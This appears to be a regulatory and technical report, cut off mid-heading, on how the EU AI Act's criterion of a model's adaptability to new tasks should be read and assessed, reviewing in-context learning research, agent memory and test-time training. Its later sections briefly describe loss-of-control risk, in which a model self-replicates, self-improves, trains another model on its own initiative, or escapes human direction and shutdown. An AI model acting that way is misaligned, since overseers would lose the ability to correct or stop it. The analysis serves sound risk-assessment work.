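# Autonomous adaptation to new tasks without retraining as a risk factor in general-purpose AI models

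## What EU law says about adaptability, and the terms needed to read it

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant, is software that can do many kinds of work, including some its developers did not train it for. If a user pastes in the rules of a card game invented that morning, or the manual of a machine that went on sale last week, the model may play the game or answer questions about the machine, although nothing inside it has changed. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024, lists this ability (or something close to it) among the criteria the European Commission can use to decide that a model poses "systemic risk". The Act neither defines the ability nor provides a test for it, so anyone who has to assess it starts from a few words in an annex, which take some technical vocabulary to understand.

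### Weights, context and harness

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a program runs the model on a very large body of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and every user of that version uses the same weights.

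Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller round of training, often on examples of a single task. It changes the model's weights, so it is a form of retraining. For example, a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts is retraining it.

The context is everything the model can read while it produces an answer, including the request, any documents, worked examples and the results of earlier steps. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task better because of information in its context. The improvement disappears when that information is removed. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It gives the model its input, runs tools such as web search, and may save notes to a file and put them back into the context the next day. A model with fixed weights can then appear to remember earlier work because the harness has saved notes about it.

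In these terms, adaptability can be defined as how well and how quickly a model comes to perform a task that is new to it, without retraining. Autonomy is a separate measure of how much of the work the model does without human help, including finding out what the task requires. For example, a model might pick up a new task at once from a good manual but still need a person to find the manual.

### The two routes in Article 51

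Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such a model displays "significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

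Under Article 3(64), a model's capabilities are high-impact if they are at least equal to those "recorded" in the leading general-purpose models, so the threshold changes as those models do. The word "recorded" could be a problem for adaptability, because if nobody has measured a capability in the leading models, an assessor has nothing to compare against.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider, through the firms that build on the model, to the people who use those firms' products.

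Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, and a model can enter that class in two ways. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the rule as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Under point (a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools and methods, including benchmarks. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Under point (b), the Commission designates a model after deciding, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Of the two routes, only the second refers to adaptability by name, through the Annex XIII criteria, but point (a) does not prevent evaluators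 from testing for it.

Training compute is a proxy for capability, but an incomplete proxy for adaptability. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes compute used to enhance the model before deployment, such as through pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It does not include what the model later learns from its context. Larger training runs may well produce models that learn better in use, and the threshold would then capture some adaptability indirectly. But it cannot distinguish between two models that were trained with the same amount of compute and learn unfamiliar tasks at different speeds.

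The compute threshold may also not stay useful for long. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document providers can use to demonstrate compliance, warned that a figure suited to a handful of models when the Act passed might soon be out of date. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk obligations. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. If the compute threshold becomes less useful, classification will depend more on evidence about capabilities, and so on how Annex XIII is interpreted.

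The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It altered Annex I, deleted two entries from Annex VIII and added a new Annex XIV, but it did not change Annex XIII, so the 2024 wording on adaptability remains.

### Annex XIII, point (e), phrase by phrase

Annex XIII has seven criteria, and adaptability falls under point (e). The other six concern the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach in the internal market, and the number of registered end-users.

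The criterion in point (e) is its opening phrase, "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". The words "including considering" introduce the remaining items, so these are aspects of an evaluation, and none has a fixed weight.

The next item is "the number of tasks without additional training". The phrase lacks a verb, but it presumably means the number of tasks the model can perform without additional training, which would be a measure of breadth. The Act has no rule for telling tasks apart, so translation could count as one task, or as thousands if every pair of languages is separate. It also sets no minimum level of performance for a task to count.

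The next phrase is "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". "Learn" suggests that the model becomes able to do something it could not do before, which a single score on a fixed benchmark does not capture. "New" could mean that the task postdates the training data, that the developer never trained the model for it, or merely that nobody has yet seen the model do it. "Distinct" also appears in the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63), and probably excludes trivial variations, such as the same puzzle with different numbers.

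The list ends with the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Autonomy is therefore a separate item from adaptability, much as it is a separate term in the technical vocabulary.

The main difficulty is the scope of the words "without additional training". Grammatically, they qualify the number of tasks, and they don't obviously apply to adaptability, which comes after the comma. It is therefore unclear whether a model that quickly takes on new work after a little fine-tuning counts as adaptable under point (e).

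There is a fair case that adaptability here includes retraining. Drafters who wanted "without additional training" to apply to both the number of tasks and adaptability could have placed it in front of both. In machine learning, "learning" most often means training, the process that changes weights. The drafting history gives this reading some further, weaker support. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a law article on systemic risk in the Act, recounts how the release of ChatGPT pushed the negotiations towards what people then called foundation models. It describes the models that the final Act covers as ones that can be fine-tuned for a wide range of downstream tasks. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 had defined a foundation model partly by whether it "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks". In that setting, adapting a model included retraining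 it.

One argument against counting fine-tuning is that point (e) is about evaluating the capabilities of "the model", and a fine-tuned model is arguably no longer quite the same one. Counting fine-tuning might also make the item uninformative, because developers can fine-tune most capable models for most narrow tasks, given enough examples and computing time. The evaluation would therefore have to measure how much data and effort the fine-tuning took, and nothing in point (e) suggests such a measure.

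A stricter reader might take "learn" to mean only retraining. In-context learning would then fall under the preceding phrase, because a task that the model manages using examples in its context is still a task "without additional training". Point (e) therefore covers adaptation with fixed weights on any of these readings, but the reading determines which phrase applies, and so whether to measure the number of tasks or how learning progresses. An assessor who reports results with fixed weights separately from results after fine-tuning will have usable results under any of these readings.

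A recital sets out the reasons for a rule, and courts use it in interpretation. Recital 111 paraphrases the Annex XIII criteria and mentions training data, business and end users, input and output modalities, "level of autonomy and scalability" and tools, but it omits adaptability and the number of tasks without additional training. The European Commission's short summary of the designation criteria lists capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools, and also omits adaptability. These omissions don't remove anything from the annex, because both lists begin with "such as", and a recital could not do so anyway. They do mean that neither of the two most obvious places to look for an official explanation of adaptability contains one.

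Gaps like this are common in this part of the Act. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, as saying that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Carey goes further and argues that systemic risk, which was added late in the drafting, serves as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that the Act leaves private actors to decide much of its content. This complaint seems fair for adaptability, since the Act does not specify what the word covers, and providers and evaluators will probably be the first to give it a practical meaning.

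### The matching item in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice contains a similar phrase, and its drafts separate the elements of point (e) of Annex XIII. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes the entry "Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks" in its list of model capabilities that may cause systemic risk, omitting the word "distinct" from the Annex XIII wording. The draft adds that many of the listed capabilities also matter for beneficial uses, and that a model can show them without posing systemic risk. It describes the capabilities as things to consider in risk analysis, not as risks in themselves.

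The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was the basis for the last round of drafting. By the final version, the combined entry had been split into separate entries. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) lists fourteen model capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1. Item 5 is "capabilities to operate autonomously", item 6 is "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks", and item 10 covers capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve or modify the model's own implementation environment. Scalability has moved to a separate list of affordances, which are features of a model's configuration and surroundings. The table traces each part of point (e) through the later texts.

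| Annex XIII, point (e) | Recital 111 | *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Final Code, by Samwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks without additional training | Absent | Absent from the capability list | Absent from the capability list |
| Adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks | Absent | One entry with autonomy and scalability; "distinct" dropped | Item 6, on its own; "distinct" dropped |
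| Level of autonomy | Present | Same entry as adaptability; also under human oversight | Item 5; also under human oversight |
| Scalability | Present | Same entry as adaptability | Among the affordances |
| Tools it has access to | Present | Among the affordances | Item 13 (using tools); access to tools among the affordances |

Testing whether a model can run for hours without supervision gives evidence on item 5, but may reveal little about item 6 if every step was familiar to the model. Item 10 is also distinct from item 6, because a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game without altering itself.

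The appendix lists all these capabilities as "non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources", for providers to use when identifying the risks their models may pose. The glossary defines a risk source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. It also says that "including" and its grammatical variants introduce a set that is non-exhaustive but is nonetheless the minimum. Since the list begins "Model capabilities include", a provider that follows the Code can add to it but probably cannot skip item 6. However, adaptive learning is missing from the Code's description of loss of control, one of the specified risks that signatories must always identify. That description mentions self-reasoning, self-replication and self-improvement, among other things.

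The Code's glossary does not define "adaptively learn", but its definition of "model" says that one model may have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with access to different tools. The broader reading of adaptability, which includes fine-tuning, therefore looks somewhat more natural under the Code than under the Act. This cannot settle what Annex XIII means, because the Act's Article 3 definitions take precedence over the glossary, and signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

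### "Adaptiveness after deployment", and rules outside the EU

The Act's definition of an AI system uses a similar word, "adaptiveness", which is easy to confuse with adaptability in Annex XIII. Under Article 3(1), as reproduced on SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* page, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 explains this as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a system without adaptiveness can still be an AI system. Adaptiveness concerns the whole system, whereas Annex XIII concerns the model inside it. It also involves a change after deployment, while a model with fixed weights can learn a task from its context without changing. The two can overlap in practice, because a system whose harness saves notes from each job and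 feeds them back into the context has arguably changed in use, although its model has not. Even so, evidence that a system is adaptive under Article 3(1) doesn't establish that its model is adaptable under Annex XIII, or vice versa.

Outside the EU, the nearest provisions seem to use adaptability to define a kind of model, without treating the capacity to learn new tasks as a separate factor in judging risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a foundation model partly as one "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", which is nearly the European Parliament's wording from 2023, but it classes such a model as a "frontier" model based on training compute above 10^26 operations. The United States executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models that showed high performance at seriously dangerous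 tasks or could easily be modified to do so. This is closer to treating adaptability as a risk factor, but it concerns changes made to a model, so it is mainly relevant to fine-tuning. The second draft of the EU Code cited several international documents as a check on whether a risk is already widely recognized, including the Hiroshima Process code of conduct and the interim international scientific report on advanced AI safety. It did not trace the entry on adaptability to any of them.

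## How a model takes on a new task while its weights stay fixed

A model's fixed weights determine what it produces for every possible context, and a context can describe a task that nobody had thought of when the developer trained the model. In principle, then, a model can take on new work without its weights changing. It is harder to explain how the model gets from the examples in its context to an answer. Researchers have proposed several accounts, and an assessor needs at least a rough grasp of them because they differ on how much a model picks up from its context and how much it brings from training.

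### GPT-3, and a small worked example

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, made this ability widely known. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model tasks purely as text, with no further training. In their "few-shot" setting, the context typically held 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. The "one-shot" setting had a single example, and the "zero-shot" setting had only an instruction.

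Some of the tasks were deliberately artificial. In one, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 got about 8% right from the instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. When they rotated a word's letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), it scored about 4%, 22% and 38%. On words spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% in all three settings. This may be partly because GPT-3 processes text in tokens, chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, rather than in single letters.

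Brown and colleagues took the jump in performance between no examples and many as a sign that the model was learning these tasks during the test, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in training data (they couldn't confirm this). They also tried made-up words. Given "to screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence containing "screeghed", a usable but oddly spelled past tense. But in a footnote to their definition of in-context learning, they left open whether a model learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from its training. Much of the later research is about that question.

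Suppose a model's context contains three lines with an invented operation, "2 plim 5 = 9", "3 plim 1 = 7" and "1 plim 4 = 6", followed by "4 plim 3 =". The first line fits at least three rules: add the numbers and then add 2, multiply them and subtract 1, or double the first and add the second. The second line rules out the first two, which would give 6 and 2 instead of 7. The remaining rule also fits the third line, so the answer should be 11. In a new conversation without these lines, the model would have no way of knowing the rule.

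### Attention heads that copy, and heads that carry the task

Most of the research concerns transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and most large language models since. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the context and revises these vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. The first head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the line "2 plim 5 =" appeared again, circuits like this could produce the 9. They would help much less with "4 plim 3 =", which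 has no earlier answer to copy.

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed during the same short, early period in which the models' use of context improved sharply. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the researchers acknowledged, the evidence was only correlational. Their choice of measure also turned out to matter. They measured in-context learning, unusually, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

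Researchers have also looked for where a model represents the task itself. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated any task. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on properly matched examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They selected the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs for each task to get that task's "function vector".

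They could then insert the vector for antonyms, for example, into the model's internal state while it processed a single word with no examples, and the model would often produce the opposite word. Averaged over six simple tasks, accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the much larger Llama 2 (70B). These figures cover only queries that the model already answered correctly when given ten examples in the prompt, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector reproduces. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure rather than the procedure itself. This helps explain how a model selects a task it can already do, but is less useful for explaining how a model could put together a rule like plim.

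Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance badly, and the effect was greater in larger models. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads. On the older measure, which compares prediction at the 500th token with prediction at the 50th, removing induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models. The two groups of researchers had therefore been measuring partly different things, both called in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin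 training as induction heads and change later, but found none that changed the other way. They speculate that copying is a step toward the function-vector mechanism.

Induction heads still seem to be essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to predict artificial token sequences. Disabling every induction head reduced the performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. This doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because the task is close to pure pattern continuation and the experiment removed all induction heads, including any that also carried task information. The boundary between induction heads and function-vector heads may be blurred anyway. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support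 Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads that continue abstract patterns instead of literal ones, and notes that their output can be thought of as function vectors.

The evidence that function vectors (many papers call them task vectors) exist has held up, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a second method of extracting them. But they explain less than they first appeared to. According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the vectors that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the query. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, also found a type of task on which a single vector fails. These tasks combine a mapping with its reverse, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals and capitals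 into lowercase within the same prompt. Llama-7B scored 100% on this example when given ordinary examples but only 55% with a task vector, even though task vectors had worked well in each direction alone (91% and 99%).

Their explanation is that the vector acts like a single worked example, blended from the real ones. In a simplified transformer, one example supports only a "rank-one" mapping, in which every output is a multiple of the same vector. If such a mapping turned x into y and y back into x, both would be multiples of that vector, so y would be a multiple of x. Applying the mapping twice must return x, so y could only be x or −x. Consistent with this, the vector did reasonably well on copying (98%), which resembles the first case, and antonyms (73%), which resemble the second. Ordinary prompting often worked on the other two-way tasks as well, so the examples must contribute something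 that a single summary vector leaves out.

### Weighing hypotheses

Another account leaves the circuitry aside and describes what the model computes. On this view, in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Training gives the model a range of possible tasks and a prior probability for each, and the examples shift these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(task | examples) ∝ p(examples | task) × p(task)

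In the plim case, the rule "add the numbers and then add 2" might start with a higher prior probability than "double the first and add the second", but the second line has zero probability under the "add 2" rule, so that rule is ruled out.

Xie and colleagues gave the idea its best-known formal version. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), they showed that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple statistical processes can learn in context by implicit Bayesian inference, if those processes are regular enough and easy enough to tell apart. Experiments with artificial data supported this, but the theorem does not cover ordinary prompts in natural language.

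*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the next one. If it first generates results for further patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the generated results add no information. In three artificial experiments, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones. A model's performance on a new task can therefore depend on the order of the examples, even when that order is irrelevant.

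The Bayesian account can still be a good approximation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with an unusual persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Their model treats the odds that the persona c applies, as against its absence c′, as follows:

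log odds after the examples = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)]

The first term is the prior and the second is the evidence, which Bigelow and colleagues let grow more slowly than the number of examples. The predicted curve is S-shaped: behaviour hardly changes at first, then changes quickly, then levels off. Across five personas, predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98. They had chosen behaviours that the model was capable of but rarely showed, so this is mostly evidence about how examples bring out existing capabilities. Still, it suggests that a flat score over the first few examples is weak evidence that more examples won't help.

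### Something like gradient descent

The last main account compares in-context learning to training. Some theorists argue that a transformer's layers can imitate gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, without changing the model's weights.

The plim rule shows what that would involve. Suppose the answer is m₁ times the first number plus m₂ times the second, and start with both multipliers at 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over the three examples, with a step size of 0.02, moves them to 0.90 and 1.52. For "4 plim 3" that gives about 8.2, well short of 11. Repeated steps bring the multipliers towards 2 and 1, and the answer towards 11. Dong and colleagues, among others, have analysed simplified transformers with "linear" attention on problems of this form. In these models, each attention layer can carry out roughly one such step, and the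 multipliers exist only in the vectors for the current context.

*Learning without training* (2025) shows that part of a transformer produces the same output with a context as it would without the context if some of its weights were slightly different. In a simplified setting, this weight difference equals one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic layers, but they tested it only on simple linear regression and left large models for later work.

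So it is an open question whether large commercial models do anything of this kind. Papers in this area sometimes use the phrase "implicit weight updates", which a reader working on Annex XIII could take to mean that in-context learning is a kind of additional training. The phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence, and the stored weights don't change.

Some of these accounts are compatible. A model could roughly follow Bayes' rule using attention heads, and Dong et al. explain task vectors partly through gradient descent.

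### Recognizing a task or learning it

The accounts leave the question in GPT-3's footnote unsettled. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of input and answer it is shown, and relies on what it learned in training. Film reviews followed by the word "positive" or "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if the labels are assigned at random. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the pairs of inputs and answers, so the pairs have to be correct.

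An ordinary test score can't show whether a model has recognized a familiar task or learned a new one from the example pairs, so researchers change the labels in the examples. With random labels, a model that only recognizes the task may still answer correctly, because it doesn't need the pairs. With flipped labels, where every positive review is marked "negative" and vice versa, a model that relies on recognition gives the ordinary answer, and only a model that has learned the new mapping gives the flipped one. Researchers can also replace the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", as *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) illustrates, so that the labels' meanings give no clue to the answer. Even this method is imperfect, because models associate the label "0" with negative reviews.

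*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports the best-known flipped-label experiment. As more of the labels in the prompt were flipped, the accuracy of large models against the true labels fell, while that of small models barely changed. Large models tended to follow the prompt, while small ones tended to follow their training. The original GPT-3 family mostly didn't fit this pattern, probably because even its larger models did little better than guessing on many of the tasks. On one dataset, models of every size followed the flipped labels.

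Examples in a prompt can weaken a model's prior from training without removing it, so the model may follow the prompt only partly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse on a task with flipped labels than on the ordinary version, even with as many examples as the tests allowed.

Results from 2025 suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as the size of the model. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels on film reviews about 52% of the time, which is roughly chance for a two-way choice. They had apparently stopped following the old mapping without learning the new one. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion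 parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks where the context contained the needed information. Some of these models have no attention heads, although models with attention gained the most from additional examples.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction between task recognition and task learning also exists inside models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) assigns the two functions to different attention heads and uses flipped labels to check that they work independently. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) draws a similar distinction formally, between a kind of predictor that selects among tasks memorized in training and another that can handle any task from the same general family.

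Most of the models in these label experiments are small or several years old, and swapping two labels makes a task new only in a very simple way. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give recent models a more demanding test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. For each trial, their software generates a fictional scientific world, with invented names for protein classes, attributes and experiments, and random probabilities connecting them, so the world cannot have appeared in any model's training data. The model has to work out which class a protein belongs to. It chooses experiments, receives the results and states its updated probabilities, which the researchers compare with the correct Bayesian answer.

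Without written reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule, much as Falck and colleagues had found with older models. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities where an exact solution existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities in harder worlds that have no exact solution. This is good evidence that recent models can work with facts they have never seen, but they did so using a familiar method, since Bayes' rule is in any statistics textbook. Plim likewise combines familiar arithmetic in a new way under a new name.

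It therefore seems better to treat recognition and learning as two ends of a scale. Tasks between them contain new words, new facts, a new mapping or a new method, and an assessor can usually tell which of these a given task contains. The studies above mostly cover words, facts and mappings, and offer much less evidence on whether a model can learn an unfamiliar method from its context alone.

### Reasoning and trial and error within one attempt

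Written reasoning made such a difference in the protein worlds partly because whatever a model writes becomes part of its context. A reasoning model given the plim lines can write down "add the numbers and then add 2", work out that this gives 6 for the second line, note that the line has 7, and move on to another rule. Each step starts from a more informative context, even though the weights stay the same.

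A model with tools can get corrections from the results of its actions. The model proposes an action, such as a piece of code or a click on a web page. The harness carries it out and puts the result, perhaps an error message, into the context. The model then proposes its next action, and this repeats until the task is complete or the budget runs out. A model that has never seen a company's internal booking system could learn this way that the date field only accepts the month first. Unlike in the few-shot setting, no person has to prepare examples, because the model's actions produce them.

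The model needs informative feedback to adapt, but in some tasks a mistake only shows up weeks later. Its context is also finite, so in long jobs the harness has to shorten or drop earlier material. Whatever the model has worked out about the task is lost when the session ends, unless something outside the model has stored it.

### Notes and skills kept between attempts

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early, simple version of such storage. An agent (a model that a harness runs in a loop with tools) attempts a task and receives a signal of success or failure. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The harness puts this text, which contains everything the agent has learned, into the context for the next attempt at the same task.

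Later systems carry lessons over to different tasks. In ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues described in 2025, a model judges after each task whether the attempt succeeded. It then extracts a few general strategies, from failures as well as successes, and the harness saves each one with a title and a short description. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the store for the most similar entries and adds them to the context. The judging step is the weak point, because a model that mistakes a failure for a success may save bad advice and follow it in later tasks.

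Agentic Context Engineering (Zhang et al., 2025) addresses the loss of useful detail when a model repeatedly rewrites its own notes, which tend to get shorter and vaguer. The system keeps a "playbook" of separate entries and divides the work into three roles. One attempts the task, one examines the attempt for lessons, and one turns the lessons into small additions or edits, which ordinary software merges into the playbook. Older entries stay intact unless there is a specific reason to change them.

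Memory can also hold programs. The standard early example is Voyager, which Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft using GPT-4. The model proposed a goal suited to its current situation, wrote code to achieve it, and revised the code in response to errors and feedback from the game. Once a further check confirmed that the goal had been met, the harness stored the program in a skill library with a description. For later goals, the harness retrieved relevant programs, which the model could call from new ones to build complicated skills out of simple ones. A coding agent does much the same when it writes a script to read an unusual file format and saves it for next time.

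A stored program differs from a note in one respect that matters to an assessor. A note has an effect only if the model reads it and acts on it correctly, whereas a program does the same thing each time it runs. Once the library contains a working script, good results on that task may show little beyond the model's ability to find the script and run it. In both cases the adaptation sits in files, which people can read, delete or copy to another agent. If someone empties the folder, the model is back where it started. (How much a harness adds to a score is a separate matter from how it works.)

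### Cases where some weights do change

Test-time training looks similar to the user, apart from a delay, but the system briefly trains the model on the task at hand before answering. Akyürek and colleagues applied it in 2024 to puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. For each puzzle, their system made a small training set by holding out one example at a time and by rotating or mirroring the grids. It then trained a small set of additional weights on this material, used them to answer, and started afresh for the next puzzle. Because weights change, this is retraining in the sense used here, even though it is temporary and happens automatically, without anyone at the provider deciding on it case by case.

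A model can also cause weights to change through its output. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write training examples from new material, then fine-tuned the same model on them. An agent with computing power and training software could train a different model this way. The agent's own weights would stay fixed, so one could say that it handled the task without additional training, although the outcome is a newly trained model. In such cases, the assessor has to ask whether weights changed, which model's weights they were, and whether a person, a fixed procedure or the model itself started the change.

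| Case | Do weights change? | Whose? | Who starts the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | No | Nobody's; only the context changes | The user, or a harness that inserts the examples |
| Persistent memory | No | Nobody's; stored text changes | The harness, by a fixed procedure, or the model when it chooses to save a note |
| Skill library | No | Nobody's; stored programs change | Usually the model, which writes the program; the harness stores it |
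| Test-time training | Yes, often only for one task | The model's own, or a small set added to it | A procedure that the system's developer set up and that runs automatically |
| Provider fine-tuning | Yes, and the change lasts | Those of a new version of the model | The provider |
| A model that trains another model | Yes | The second model's; the first model's stay fixed | The person who assigned the job, or the first model if it chose to train as a way of completing a wider task |

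## Why adaptability may raise systemic risk, and the objections

A model does no harm by working out the plim rule from three lines of text. The same ability counts as a source of systemic risk only if it leads to serious harm, which it might do in at least five ways. The arguments for these rest on different premises, and some have much better evidence than others.

### The four harms the Code specifies

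The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four "specified systemic risks" that signatories must always identify. The first is enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The second is cyber offence, which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. Both include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increasing their potential impact. The third is loss of control, which means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

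None of the four entries mentions learning new tasks. The text connects the two only generally, by stating that the list takes into account the sources of risk in the same appendix, which include adaptive learning. The self-improvement and self-replication in the loss-of-control entry go beyond picking up a task from context. The manipulation entry comes closest, because it singles out personalised targeting, "particularly through multi-turn interactions". A model that adjusts its arguments to what someone has said over a long conversation is adapting to its context. But the entry doesn't describe this as learning, and it would apply equally to a model choosing from a stock of familiar tactics.

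Any more specific link between adaptability and one of these harms is therefore an inference, and an assessor who relies on such a link should be able to state its premises.

### Uses that nobody tested

Evaluators test a finite list of tasks before release. Afterwards, users can give the model documents, tools and feedback that the evaluators never considered, and it may learn to do a task that was not on the list. For this to raise systemic risk, the new task has to be harmful and the earlier tests must have failed to predict that the model could do it. The second condition is more doubtful. If scores on known cyber tasks predict how well a model handles an unfamiliar one, it matters much less that the list was incomplete.

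Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a legal version of this argument in *Regulating AI Agents*. They write that the AI Act tacitly assumes risk profiles stay relatively stable after deployment, and that this assumption becomes unreliable for agents that can act and adapt by themselves. A model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with a particular harness, set of tools and working environment.

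The opening example is a vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran in an office for the company. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Good results in one setting did not carry over to another. However, this example shows a model being unexpectedly incompetent, while the argument about untested uses depends on a model being unexpectedly good at something harmful.

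### Capability that training compute does not count

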